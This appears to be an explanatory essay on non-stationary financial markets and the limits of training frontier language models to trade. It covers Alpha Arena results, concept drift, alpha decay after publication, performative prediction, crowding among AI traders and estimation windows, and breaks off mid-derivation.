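# Non-Stationary Financial Markets and the Limits of Frontier-Model Training

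## Markets, changing distributions and how frontier models are trained

Financial markets are non-stationary, meaning the probability distribution that generates their data changes over time. A trading strategy, whether a person devised it or a computer learned it, relies on a relation between what a trader can observe today and how prices move next. The strategy can stop working when that relation changes, and one reason it changes is that traders act on it.

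Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They solve hard mathematics problems and write most of the code at the companies that make them, yet most have lost money in public trading tests. In the best-known test, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gives each model $10,000 to trade without human help. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only six of the 32 results in one round were profitable. Nof1 concludes that models need training designed for trading. This may be right, but the losses alone are not enough to establish it, because traders also lose money through bad luck, fees and oversized bets, or because there was no profit to find.

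### Returns, edge and costs

A return is the gain or loss on an asset divided by its starting price. A trader who buys a share at $100 and sells it at $100.30 earns a return of 0.3%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, or how much they typically differ from their average. If daily returns are independent, volatility grows with the square root of the number of trading days. A year has about 252 of these, so a share with a daily volatility of 1% has a yearly volatility of about 16%.

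Edge, also called alpha, is expected return beyond what the market, or the risk taken, would give. If the market's expected return is 8% and that of an equally risky fund is 10%, the fund's edge is two percentage points. Making money doesn't prove that a fund has edge, because a fund that gains 20% while the market gains 25% would have done better by holding the market. Professionals seldom beat the market. *Beating the market is hard, even for AI* (Tang, 2025) cites figures showing that roughly 86% of actively managed US large-company funds lagged the S&P 500 index over ten years.

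The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A fund that averages 10% a year when safe government bills pay 4%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. The ratio depends on the period over which each return is measured. Nof1 showed each model its own Sharpe ratio at every decision, and one log in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows the account of Anthropic's Claude up 23% in a little over two days with a Sharpe ratio of 0.026. That ratio was presumably calculated from returns over periods of a few minutes, since it would make no sense as a yearly figure.

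Trading costs include fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and slippage, which is the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the order gets. The FinRL Contest, a competition for trading programs, charges 0.1% on each purchase and each sale in a simulated Apple stock task. At that rate, the 0.3% gain above shrinks to 0.1%. A trader with no edge who buys and sells with a whole account 100 times loses about 18% of it. Leverage, which means holding positions larger than one's own capital, increases trading costs relative to that capital. At ten times leverage, buying and selling once costs 2% of the trader's own money. In Alpha Arena's early trial runs, trading costs dominated the results because the models took quick, tiny gains that the fees erased.

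A backtest simulates a strategy on past data. Suppose a researcher tests a strategy of buying any share that falls more than 5% in a day and selling it the next day. Over ten years of prices, the strategy produces 700 trades with an average gain of 0.3%, or 0.1% after costs. These results are unreliable if the simulation has look-ahead bias, which is the use of information that was not available at the simulated date. This bias is hard to prevent when the simulation uses a model that was trained on text about those ten years.

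### What stationarity means

A series of returns r₁, r₂, r₃, … is *strictly stationary* if, for any dates t₁, …, tₖ and any shift h, the returns on those dates have the same joint distribution as the returns on the dates t₁ + h, …, tₖ + h. *Weak stationarity* concerns only the mean, variance and covariances. The mean must be constant, the variance must be finite and constant, and the covariance between two returns must depend only on how far apart they are in time.

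A strictly stationary series with finite variance is also weakly stationary, but a weakly stationary series may not be strictly stationary. For example, a share might move up or down by exactly 1% with equal probability on odd days, and have a normally distributed return with mean zero and standard deviation 1% on even days. If all the returns are independent, their mean, variance and covariances never change, so the series is weakly stationary. It is not strictly stationary, because a fall of more than 3% is impossible on odd days but happens on about one even day in 740. That difference matters a good deal to someone who trades with borrowed money.

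Prices can be non-stationary even when returns are stationary. In the simplest model, a random walk, today's log price is yesterday's log price plus an independent random return. With a daily volatility of 1%, the typical distance from the starting price is about 10% after 100 days and 20% after 400. The price doesn't tend to revert to any level, but every daily return comes from the same distribution. A long climb or a record high is therefore not evidence that the distribution of returns has changed. The non-stationarity of prices is one reason researchers usually model returns rather than price levels.

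Changing volatility is weaker evidence than it looks, too. Turbulent days cluster, and a standard family of models known as GARCH reproduces the clustering with rules that never change. Measure returns in percent, and let

tomorrow's variance = 0.02 + 0.08 × (today's return)² + 0.90 × today's variance.

If the variance starts at 1, which is a volatility of 1%, a 5% fall raises the next day's variance to 0.02 + 2.00 + 0.90 = 2.92, a volatility of 1.7%. The excess over 1 then takes about 34 days to halve on average. The equation stays the same throughout and the series is stationary, although a trader living through those weeks would say that the market had changed.

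A market that switches between calm and turbulent regimes (periods of roughly stable behaviour) with fixed daily probabilities is also stationary in the long run. A trader whose data cover only calm years will still be unprepared for turbulence and lose money when it arrives. A longer history will help if the regimes recur, because it will contain earlier turbulent periods to learn from, but it may contain nothing relevant if the process itself has changed.

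### Covariate shift and concept drift

Let x stand for what a trader observes and y for the return that follows. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) describes what follows once it has occurred.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a trading rule is to buy a share after it falls 5%. The share might fall that far twice in a quiet year and twenty times in a crisis year. If the average rebound is still 0.3%, the rule works as well as before. A model trained on quiet years may still handle the crisis badly because its training data contains few such falls, but the old examples remain correct, and a researcher can give the relevant ones more weight. Covariate shift can also reduce a strategy's income even if the rule still works. If each trade earns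 0.1% after costs, a year with two trades brings in a tenth as much as a year with twenty.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, falls of 5% may happen as often as before while the average return on the next day goes from +0.3% to −0.1%, perhaps because other traders have spotted the rebound and now buy the same afternoon. No reweighting of the old examples helps, because they show a rebound that, on average, no longer happens. JonLuca's blog essay *Markets as the ultimate RL environment* contrasts this with the simulators in which AI researchers often train agents. An exploit in a simulator works until someone changes the code, whereas a price gap between two exchanges closes as a trading program exploits it.

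Whether a change looks like concept drift or only a shift in inputs depends partly on what the trader measures. Suppose shares rebound when interest rates are falling but not when rates are rising. A trader who watches only prices will see the rebounds stop when rates start to rise, which looks like concept drift. A trader who also watches rates will see that the relation still holds and only the mix of inputs has shifted. More information can therefore turn some apparent concept drift into a shift in inputs, which is a milder problem. The models in Alpha Arena's first season had little chance of this because they received numerical market data and no news.

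### Losing money when nothing has changed

Noise alone can make a good strategy lose money for a long time. If single trades under the 5% rule have a standard deviation of 4%, the average of 20 independent trades has a standard error of about 0.9%, nine times the 0.1% edge left after costs. The rule would lose money in roughly 45 of 100 such runs. Noise can also make a bad strategy look good. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) found by simulation that a trader acting at random would match the mid-contest profit of Alpha Arena's leading model about one time in ten.

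A trader whose forecasts are right can still be ruined by betting too much. If a gambler has a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet and stakes a quarter of their remaining money every time, they will lose about half their money in a typical run of 100 bets, because recovering from a 25% loss takes more than a 25% gain. With a 10% stake, they would make a profit in a typical run. Alpha Arena left bet sizes to the models. In the log with the 23% gain, Claude held positions worth about $91,000 on an account of $12,300, so a 1% fall across all of them would have cost more than 7% of the account.

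The 5% rule may never have had an edge. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market. If this holds for the rule, the rebound in the backtest was luck, and updating the model every night would not have helped because there was no real pattern to learn.

### How developers train frontier models

The models in these contests are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. Their output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, usually in stages.

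In pretraining, the first stage, the developer assembles a large, fixed collection of text and code, and the model predicts each fragment from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69. The training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the average penalty across the collection.

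The next stage is fine-tuning on a smaller set of example answers and human judgements, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Lopez-Lira's (2025) lecture slides, *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, reduce the training to these two tasks, predicting the next word and generating text that people find helpful. The slides list coding and mathematical reasoning among the abilities that emerged without explicit training, and the list ends with "Forecasting?" and "Trading?".

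Developers now train models directly on coding and mathematics instead of waiting for those skills to emerge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they give the model many tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or solving a problem with a known answer. The model makes several attempts at each task, the computer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can also measure profit, but profit is a far noisier signal than a passed test.

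After the developer releases the model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed until the next release. Users can supply new documents, prices or notes, but according to The Finance Lab, a finance website, these alter the model's input without changing its weights. In Alpha Arena, for example, the system sent each model fresh market and account data every two or three minutes and asked for a decision. In one Bitcoin trade, Claude reviewed its position 443 times in a row over less than 16 hours, with the same weights each time. The models had no record of their earlier decisions, and Nof1 acknowledged that this limited their ability to adapt or learn from mistakes.

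A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour in response to recent data in its input, which is called in-context adaptation. Similarly, a trader following the fixed rule "hold the share if its average return over the past 60 days is positive" buys and sells as conditions change. Whether the model's behaviour changes in the right direction depends on how it learned to use such data during training.

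### The assumption behind the training

Training lowers a model's average error on its training tasks, but users care about its average error on the tasks they bring. Training error is a good guide to error on users' tasks if the two sets of tasks are similar, or if what the model learned in training carries over to users' tasks.

Training on static data assumes that what the model learns will remain true. This is a safe assumption in mathematics, where a proof that was valid last year is valid today. Software changes more, but a programmer or a model can read the new documentation and run the tests. The assumption is less safe in markets because of concept drift, which means that the same input may call for the opposite action a year later, and there is no documentation of the change to consult. In *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna, Nazari (2025) draws this contrast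 between language models trained on static data and markets that reward systems able to adapt. The talk offers only an argument, made by a trading firm for its own field.

Recent tests show how much the assumption can inflate a trading model's scores. Everesteer tested AI agents that ranked futures contracts, and compared their scores on randomly chosen validation days with their scores on a private test. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reported in December 2026 that the random-day scores were more than 0.2 higher, on a rank-correlation measure, in 26 of 28 runs. Testing in chronological order narrowed the gap. Random validation days closely resemble the training days because they are scattered among them. Information can also leak between neighbouring days, so not all of the gap can count as evidence of a changing market.

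### Nof1's thesis

Nof1's core thesis is that today's frontier models "require purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade effectively", according to a May 2026 press release from SUI Group, an investor in Nof1. SUI Group also said that Alpha Arena had validated this thesis. TokenPost's *AI Trading Startup Nof1 Tests Whether Autonomous Models Can Beat Hedge Funds* gives the reasoning behind it, which is that developers designed these models mainly to predict text, a different job from allocating capital.

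Nof1 has a financial interest in the answer. It raised $15 million in the funding round announced in the press release, including $3 million from SUI Group, and it plans to develop its own trading models and sell the public a platform built on them. SUI Group hopes to use the models to earn returns on its treasury. None of this makes the thesis false, but "validated" is much too strong. Nof1 ran the first-season models as their developers had released them, with no training for the task. The models' losses are a reason to doubt that general training is enough, but they are not evidence that special training would have done better, because no specially trained model took part.

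The thesis also combines two claims, one about infrastructure and one about training. Infrastructure means the data, tools and instructions around a model, and a firm can improve all of these without changing the weights. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, emphasized infrastructure when he told Bloomberg, in the article that ThinkAdvisor reprinted, that models need "a very sophisticated harness and scaffolding and data platform" to have a chance. If better infrastructure alone made the models profitable, the case for new training would be weaker.

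Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, by the trading firm Optiver, reports that language models performed broadly comparably to the firm's interns on its intern exam, where the interns' median score was 61%. The models' errors clustered in complex cases such as pricing around elections, so their main weakness is evidently not a lack of textbook trading knowledge. However, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* that a model fine-tuned on expert labels beat frontier models at identifying financial documents relevant to investors. The work came from the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, which sells the fine-tuning service they used. The result supports specialised training, but experts can label a document immediately, and the label does not depend on what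 other traders do later.

A fair test would give a general model and a specially trained one the same data, tools, costs and limits on bet size, and run both for long enough to tell skill from luck. It would also compare them with simple strategies such as buying and holding. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) lists Nof1's plans, which include longer contests, a buy-and-hold comparison and a second season built around its own models. As of late November 2026, that season had not begun.

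## Why patterns in market data change and fade

Patterns in market data change for two broad reasons. One is a change outside the market, such as a new central bank policy or new exchange rules. The other is trading itself, because buying on a signal pushes the price up and uses up part of the profit that the signal predicted. Outside changes can strengthen, weaken or reverse a pattern, and old conditions sometimes return. Competition mostly weakens patterns, since a pattern usually yields less profit per dollar as more money is traded on it. Retraining a model on recent data may help it adapt to a new policy, but it can't restore profits that competition has removed.

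### Changes from outside the market

A policy change can end a pattern in minutes. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and traders could buy euros near that floor with little apparent risk. On 15 January 2015, the bank removed the floor without warning, and the euro lost well over a tenth of its value against the franc the same day. Training a model on more data from the years before the removal, when the floor held, would only have made it more confident in buying euros near 1.20 francs.

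New rules can change what a strategy earns even if its forecasts stay just as good. Until 2001, US exchanges quoted most share prices in sixteenths of a dollar, so the gap between buying and selling prices was at least 6.25 cents. Switching to cents cut the minimum gap to one cent, which reduced the income of traders who earned the gap and saved money for those who paid it. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, US regulators temporarily banned short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall) in about 800 financial companies, so a strategy that bet against weak banks could not open new positions.

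A new trading venue can bring in people with different views. In December 2017 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched Bitcoin futures, which gave large investors a regulated way to bet against Bitcoin. Earlier prices were set when such investors had few ways to act on a pessimistic view.

A longer-lasting pattern broke in 2022. For most of the two decades before, high-quality US bonds tended to rise when shares fell, and many investors held both for that reason. The table compares shares and bonds in three bad years for shares, using the S&P 500 with dividends for shares and the Bloomberg US Aggregate index for bonds.

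| Year | Shares | Bonds | 60% shares, 40% bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −22.1% | +10.3% | −9.1% |
| 2008 | −37.0% | +5.2% | −20.1% |
| 2022 | −18.1% | −13.0% | −16.1% |

In 2002 the bonds in the mixed portfolio offset almost a third of the loss on the shares. In 2022 they added 5.2 percentage points to the loss. The correlation between monthly share and bond returns also turned from mostly negative to positive and stayed mostly positive in 2023, which suggests that the shared fall in 2022 was more than a coincidence.

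The usual explanation is inflation. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise. When investors mainly fear a recession, they sell shares and expect the central bank to cut rates, so bond prices rise. In 2022 they mainly feared inflation, which reached 9.1% in June. The Federal Reserve raised the top of its target range for interest rates from 0.25% to 4.5% over the year, and higher rates pushed down the prices of both shares and bonds.

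A rise in correlation raises a portfolio's risk even if neither asset becomes more volatile. Suppose shares have a yearly volatility of 15% and bonds 5%. A portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds has a volatility of 8.6% if their correlation is −0.3, and 10.1% if it is +0.5. A fund that had borrowed money to reach a target risk, based on the lower correlation, would overshoot the target by 18% and might have to sell at a bad time.

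US shares and bonds had also moved together for much of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, so this break was not entirely new. A model trained only on data since 2000 had almost no examples of this pattern to learn from, while a longer history included several relevant years. Regime-switching models suit changes of this kind because they estimate which of several recurring regimes the market is in. A trader who tracked inflation would also have had some warning.

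In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such breaks. The Lucas critique holds that a statistical relation estimated under one policy partly reflects what people expect from that policy. When the policy changes, people change their behaviour, and the old estimate predicts poorly. For example, a strong jobs report is good news for shares while investors trust the central bank to keep rates low. If the bank is fighting inflation, the same report can push shares down because it makes a rate rise more likely. Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints, which a new policy doesn't change, and derive their behaviour from those, but this is hard for a trading model to do. A trader who reads the bank's statements can at least learn that the policy has changed, although there may be no data yet on how prices behave under the new one.

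### How competition shrinks an edge

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to collect. If they did, anyone could get the benefit of the information by looking at the price, so nobody would pay to collect it, and prices could not reflect it. The market therefore settles where prices are slightly wrong and informed traders earn about enough to cover their costs. A fund that invests $1 billion and spends $3 million a year on research needs that research to add 0.3% a year to its returns to break even.

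This means that some edge has to exist before research costs are subtracted, so a trading model could find one. It also means that an edge that seems to require no costly research is suspicious. If language models make it cheap to read every company filing, the reward for reading them should shrink, because it compensated traders for work that used to be expensive.

A simple model shows how fast competition can shrink an edge. Suppose N equal traders all use the same signal, which offers a net edge of 12 basis points (hundredths of a percent) to the first dollar. The edge falls in a straight line as they use more capital. Measure capital in units that each lower the edge by one basis point. If the traders use Q units in total, the edge is 12 − Q, and a trader who uses q units earns

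q × (12 − Q).

A trader who adds a little capital earns the current edge on the new money but lowers the edge on the money they already have in use. The two effects balance when q = 12 − Q. The traders are alike, so Q = Nq, and solving for q gives 12/(N + 1). The remaining edge is also 12/(N + 1).

A lone trader therefore earns a return of 6 basis points, which falls to 2 when there are five traders. A model trained on data from the one-trader period will forecast three times the return it earns once there are five. Each trader's total profit falls even more, from 36 to 4, because each uses a third as much capital. A backtest that ignores the trader's effect on prices would show the full 12 basis points in either case.

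These figures apply only if every trader adjusts their position size. If each of the five traders keeps trading the 6 units that suited the lone trader, Q is 30 and the edge becomes 12 − 30 = −18 basis points. The straight line describes a real market only crudely, and few traders know its slope, but the example shows that a trading program with a fixed position size can start losing money on a signal that would remain profitable at a smaller size.

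Andrew Lo, a finance economist at MIT, proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis in 2004 to describe how traders move toward an equilibrium over time. In his account, groups such as pension funds, hedge funds and private investors compete for profit opportunities much as species compete for food. They learn by trial and error, unsuccessful traders leave the market, and a strategy's returns depend on how many others pursue it. The market for ten-year US government bonds is very efficient, more so than the market for Renaissance paintings, because many similar traders compete over small gains.

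On this view, an edge can come back. If three of the five traders in the example give up, the two who remain can earn 12/3 = 4 basis points. Lo's own example is betting that company mergers will be completed, which became unprofitable as merger activity declined after 2001 and became popular again when activity picked up. The hypothesis is more a framework than a precise theory, and it is hard to refute because it allows for both efficient and inefficient periods. It is still a reason not to treat a strategy's past average return as a constant.

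### What happened to published predictors

The best evidence that trading erodes patterns comes from academic finance. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 variables, such as a company's size or its recent price gains, that 80 peer-reviewed studies had linked to later share returns. For each variable, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst.

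They then compared each portfolio's returns during the years the original study covered (323 months on average), between the end of that study's data and its publication (56 months), and after publication (156 months). Their own data ended in 2013.

The gap between the end of a study's sample and its publication helps to separate overfitting from trading by informed investors. Researchers who try many variables will find some that fit past returns by luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new data, so an overfitted pattern should weaken as soon as the sample ends, whether or not anyone has read the study. Trading by people who learned of the pattern from the study should mostly come after publication.

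The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original samples. In a regression that compared each portfolio with its own earlier returns, the monthly return was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. The difference, 32% of the original return, is the estimated effect of informed trading. Because some investors read drafts before publication, McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on overfitting and the 32% as a lower limit on the effect of publication. About 42% of the original return remained after publication, before subtracting trading costs.

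The timing suggests that early readers contributed to the decline. Returns barely fell in the first 12 months after the original samples ended, when overfitted patterns should already have weakened. They were more than 0.2 points lower for the rest of the time before publication. Estimates for such short periods are imprecise, so this evidence is weak.

A general decline in trading costs could also have made all such patterns fade, with or without publication. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with the average of the others in the same month, and still found a fall of 53% after publication. Other evidence points to informed trading too:

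- Trading volume rose after publication in the shares that the portfolios held, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares with poor predicted returns.
- Returns after publication were higher for portfolios of shares that are costly to trade or risky to hold, where informed investors would find it harder to remove the pattern.
- A newly published portfolio began to move more closely with portfolios already in print and less closely with those still unpublished, as it would if the same investors traded the published ones.

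The exact split is less certain than the direction. In a 2013 draft with 82 variables, McLean and Pontiff estimated the declines at about 10% and 35%, and could not distinguish the 10% from zero. The study also covers only public patterns in monthly share returns. A secret signal may last longer, and a signal that works for a few minutes may fade much faster.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that AI speeds up the process. In their theoretical model, a signal loses a constant fraction of its remaining value each month, so the time it takes to lose half is

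half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the natural rate of decay and δ is the extra decay caused by AI traders. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI traders, the half-life is 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar, it falls to about 18 months. People may be tempted to quote the 18 months as a finding, but it follows from the assumptions, and the paper's empirical section uses simulated portfolios and fund returns. The model does make a useful distinction between similar forecasts and similar software for placing orders. Two funds crowd each other if they want the same shares, even if they buy them in different ways.

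### Models that change their own data

Crowding creates a particular problem for machine learning, which normally assumes that the model doesn't affect the data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied cases where this assumption is false. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In markets, acting on a forecast often makes the forecast less accurate. If a model predicts a rise of 0.3% tomorrow and its owner buys heavily today, part of the rise happens today instead.

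Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The usual response to drift is to retrain, which means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a unique stable model if

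ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The loss function, which penalizes prediction errors, must curve upward by at least γ around its minimum, and its slope must not change faster than β as the model or the data change. The condition therefore requires the model's influence on its data to be weak enough that each round of retraining makes a smaller correction than the last.

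The 12-basis-point signal can serve as an example. Suppose the model forecasts an edge of θ, its owner trades in proportion to the forecast, and the edge that results is 12 − kθ. With a squared-error penalty, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes k < 1. Suppose the first model forecasts zero, so its owner does not trade. With k = 0.5, the forecasts from successive rounds of retraining are

0, 12, 6, 9, 7.5, 8.25, …

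and they settle at 8. With k = 1 they alternate between 0 and 12 forever. With k = 1.5 they run 0, 12, −6, 21, and the swings keep growing. Nothing outside the market has changed in any of these cases. An observer who saw only the data would nevertheless conclude that the market was drifting, and might recommend more frequent retraining.

A stable forecast is accurate, but it does not necessarily earn the most money. At the stable forecast of 8, the owner uses 4 units of capital and earns 4 × 8 = 32, while the lone trader above earned 36 by using 6. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. This is often false in markets, where rivals change their strategies and central banks change policy. A model that has reached a stable forecast may have to start again after each such change.

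*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a developer can do without this condition by choosing at random among a series of models instead of using only the latest one. The series must come from a learning method with "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the paper's example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than one half, and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, and full retraining jumps between 0 and 1. A method that takes small steps produces predictions just above and just below one half, and a random choice among these is stable. The result also covers several learners, but it guarantees only that no fixed model would have predicted the same data better, so a set of trading models could satisfy it and still lose money after costs.

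Perhaps the more practical result for traders concerns backtests. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves that data from before a model traded, however extensive, cannot show how much its trading will move prices, because those data don't include the model's orders.

Schmitt also showed that crowding can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that, on past data, the outcome is a signal H with variance 1 plus noise with variance 0.25. One model predicts H in full and a cautious one predicts a quarter of it. Their average squared errors are 0.25 and about 0.81, so the full-strength model does better in a backtest. Suppose many traders then adopt whichever model the developer chooses, and their trades move the outcome against the prediction by an amount equal to the prediction. The full-strength model's error rises to 1.25, and the cautious model's falls to 0.50. The cautious model has the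 lower error whenever the trades move the outcome by more than 0.6 times the prediction.

These results are purely theoretical, and the size of the feedback has to be measured. Schmitt shows that a backtest can be a fair guide if the model's trades are small enough to have little effect on prices. A trader can also measure the effect by varying order sizes at random and recording how prices respond. Neither trading in small sizes nor measuring the effect protects a trader whose signal is popular. In August 2007, many quantitative funds with similar positions lost heavily within days as they sold at the same time. A fund whose own trades barely affected prices could still have lost money because of the others' sales.

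### Crowding among AI traders

Several recent studies put learning programs in the same market to see how they affect each other. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulated markets for ten US shares, with other investors' demand estimated from holdings data from 1982 to 2021. One, two or five AI traders divided their money between a share and a riskless asset. Each was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with its investment return as the reward. The study compared these traders with ideal ones that knew exactly how prices formed.

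A single AI trader with wealth equal to 1% of the company's market value did fairly well, earning an average of 3.7% per period compared with 4.6% for the ideal trader. When five AI traders together had wealth equal to 10% of the market value, they lost about 1.8%, while ideal traders in the same position earned about 1.2%. The AI traders would have done better holding the riskless asset.

The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to a "learning externality". While the AI traders are learning, they all try positions at random, and each one's experiments move the prices the others learn from. In the simulation's worst case, these experiments accounted for about one point of the three-point gap. The larger cause, at 2.9 points, was the difficulty of finding the best response even to opponents who had stopped experimenting. The opponents' mistakes reduced the gap by 0.9 points. The AI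 traders still made returns less predictable, so they were removing the patterns they had learned to exploit.

All of this happened in simulation, with traders who experimented far more wildly than a real firm would allow. Gufler and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that real firms also retrain on prices that earlier algorithms helped to produce. Scale also matters, since one of the ten shares was IBM, and 1% of its market value is well over $1 billion. Alpha Arena's accounts are far too small for the models' effect on prices to explain their losses, but competition from other traders may still have removed the edge before the models started trading.

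*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), compares AI traders with humans in a theoretical model. The humans receive private information about an asset's value. The AI traders see only prices, and learn by trial and error which trading rule earns the most. Under certain conditions, the AI traders all end up with the same rule, even though they start with different ones. Each AI trader's profit then falls toward zero as their number grows, much as in the 12-basis-point example.

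In this model, the most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders. They have private information, and they trade less aggressively because they anticipate that the AI will learn from prices. The AI traders earn more than even the least sophisticated humans only when random trading is low enough for prices to be informative and the humans' information is neither very good nor very poor. Humans with very good information profit directly from it, while very poor information leaves too little in prices for the AI to learn.

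Much of this result depends on the paper's assumptions. Dou and colleagues deliberately gave the AI no private information, and their AI is a simple learning rule, not a language model that can read news and company reports. The asset's payoffs also come from the same distribution in every period, so the AI never has to adapt to outside change. The traders settle on a common rule only if their collective behaviour has a weak enough effect on what each of them earns, a technical condition familiar from performative prediction.

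Language models could also crowd into the same trades because developers train them on similar text. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and fair value could explain, then measured how similar the remainders were across models. More capable models had more similar remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The comparison covers 21 pairs but only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

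If N models each have a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging 100 such models would leave a variance of about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the models were independent. An investor who spreads money across several AI systems may therefore get much less diversification than independent systems would provide.

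Similar behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The language models received a noisy estimate of that value. As the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely, including after it changed. The researchers then gave every model a stream of comments claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

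The simulation tested an extreme case, in which all the commentary agreed and was false, and it measured pricing errors, not trading profits. A trader who ignored the comments could have profited from everyone else's mistake. Crowding can therefore create an edge as well as remove one, although a model with the same training and news as its rivals is poorly placed to exploit it.

Nobody yet knows how strong these effects are in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes mixed evidence on herding, the tendency to copy others. In experiments at the Federal Reserve, language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their input. None of the studies in the survey measures herding among AI agents that trade live.

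## How much history a model can learn from when the target moves

A trader who retrains a model to keep up with a changing market must decide how far back the training data should go. Old data may reflect a relationship that no longer holds, but dropping them leaves fewer observations to average out the noise. In a market that never changed, a longer history would always give a better estimate.

### The best window for a drifting average

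Suppose a trader estimates a strategy's expected daily return by averaging its last n daily returns. Each return equals that day's expected return plus independent noise with standard deviation s, and the expected return drifts in one direction by d per day. The noise gives the average a variance of s²/n. The returns in the window are about n/2 days old on average, so the estimate also lags behind the current expected return by about dn/2. Adding the variance to the square of this lag gives an expected squared error of

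s²/n + d²n²/4.

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. The derivative, −s²/n² + d²n/2, is zero when

n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3).

If s is 1% a day and d is 0.001 percentage points a day, the best window is about 126 days, or half a year. The table shows the errors for several windows, in percent a day. The total is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
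|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0.218 | 0.011 | 0.218 |
| 63 days | 0.126 | 0.032 | 0.130 |
| 126 days | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| 252 days | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.141 |
| 1,260 days | 0.028 | 0.630 | 0.631 |

Five years of data give a much worse estimate than one month. Even with the best window, the typical error is 0.11% a day, about three times an ordinary share's average daily return. The trader therefore often couldn't tell whether the strategy had a positive expected return.

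This drift is fast enough to change the daily return by 0.25 percentage points over a year, which can turn an excellent strategy into a terrible one. Slower drift reduces the error only modestly, because the smallest possible error is proportional to the cube root of d. If the drift were a tenth as fast, the best window would grow to 585 days, but the error would fall only by about half, to 0.05%.

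The trader could fit a sloping line and extrapolate it if the drift were steady, but real drift changes direction. Suppose instead that the expected return takes a random step each day, with standard deviation q. The squared error is then about s²/n + q²n/3, and the window that minimizes it is √3 × s/q. With q at 0.01 percentage points, that window is 173 days, and the error is again about 0.11%.

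After a sudden break, a trader can sometimes estimate the expected return better by keeping some data known to be out of date. Suppose the expected return fell by 0.1 percentage points 20 days ago. The 20 returns since then give an estimate with a typical error of 0.22 percentage points. Adding the 100 returns from before the break biases the estimate by 0.08 points, but reduces noise enough to lower the total error to 0.12 points.

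Recording prices every minute doesn't improve the estimate of the average return, because the average log return over 126 days depends only on the first and last prices. Finer data do help with signals that change every few minutes, since each day contains many separate trials.

### How long it takes to confirm an edge

Noise also makes it slow to confirm that a strategy works. The usual test divides the average excess return by its standard error to get a t-statistic. If the yearly average is m, the yearly standard deviation is σ, and there are Y years of independent returns, the standard error is σ/√Y, so

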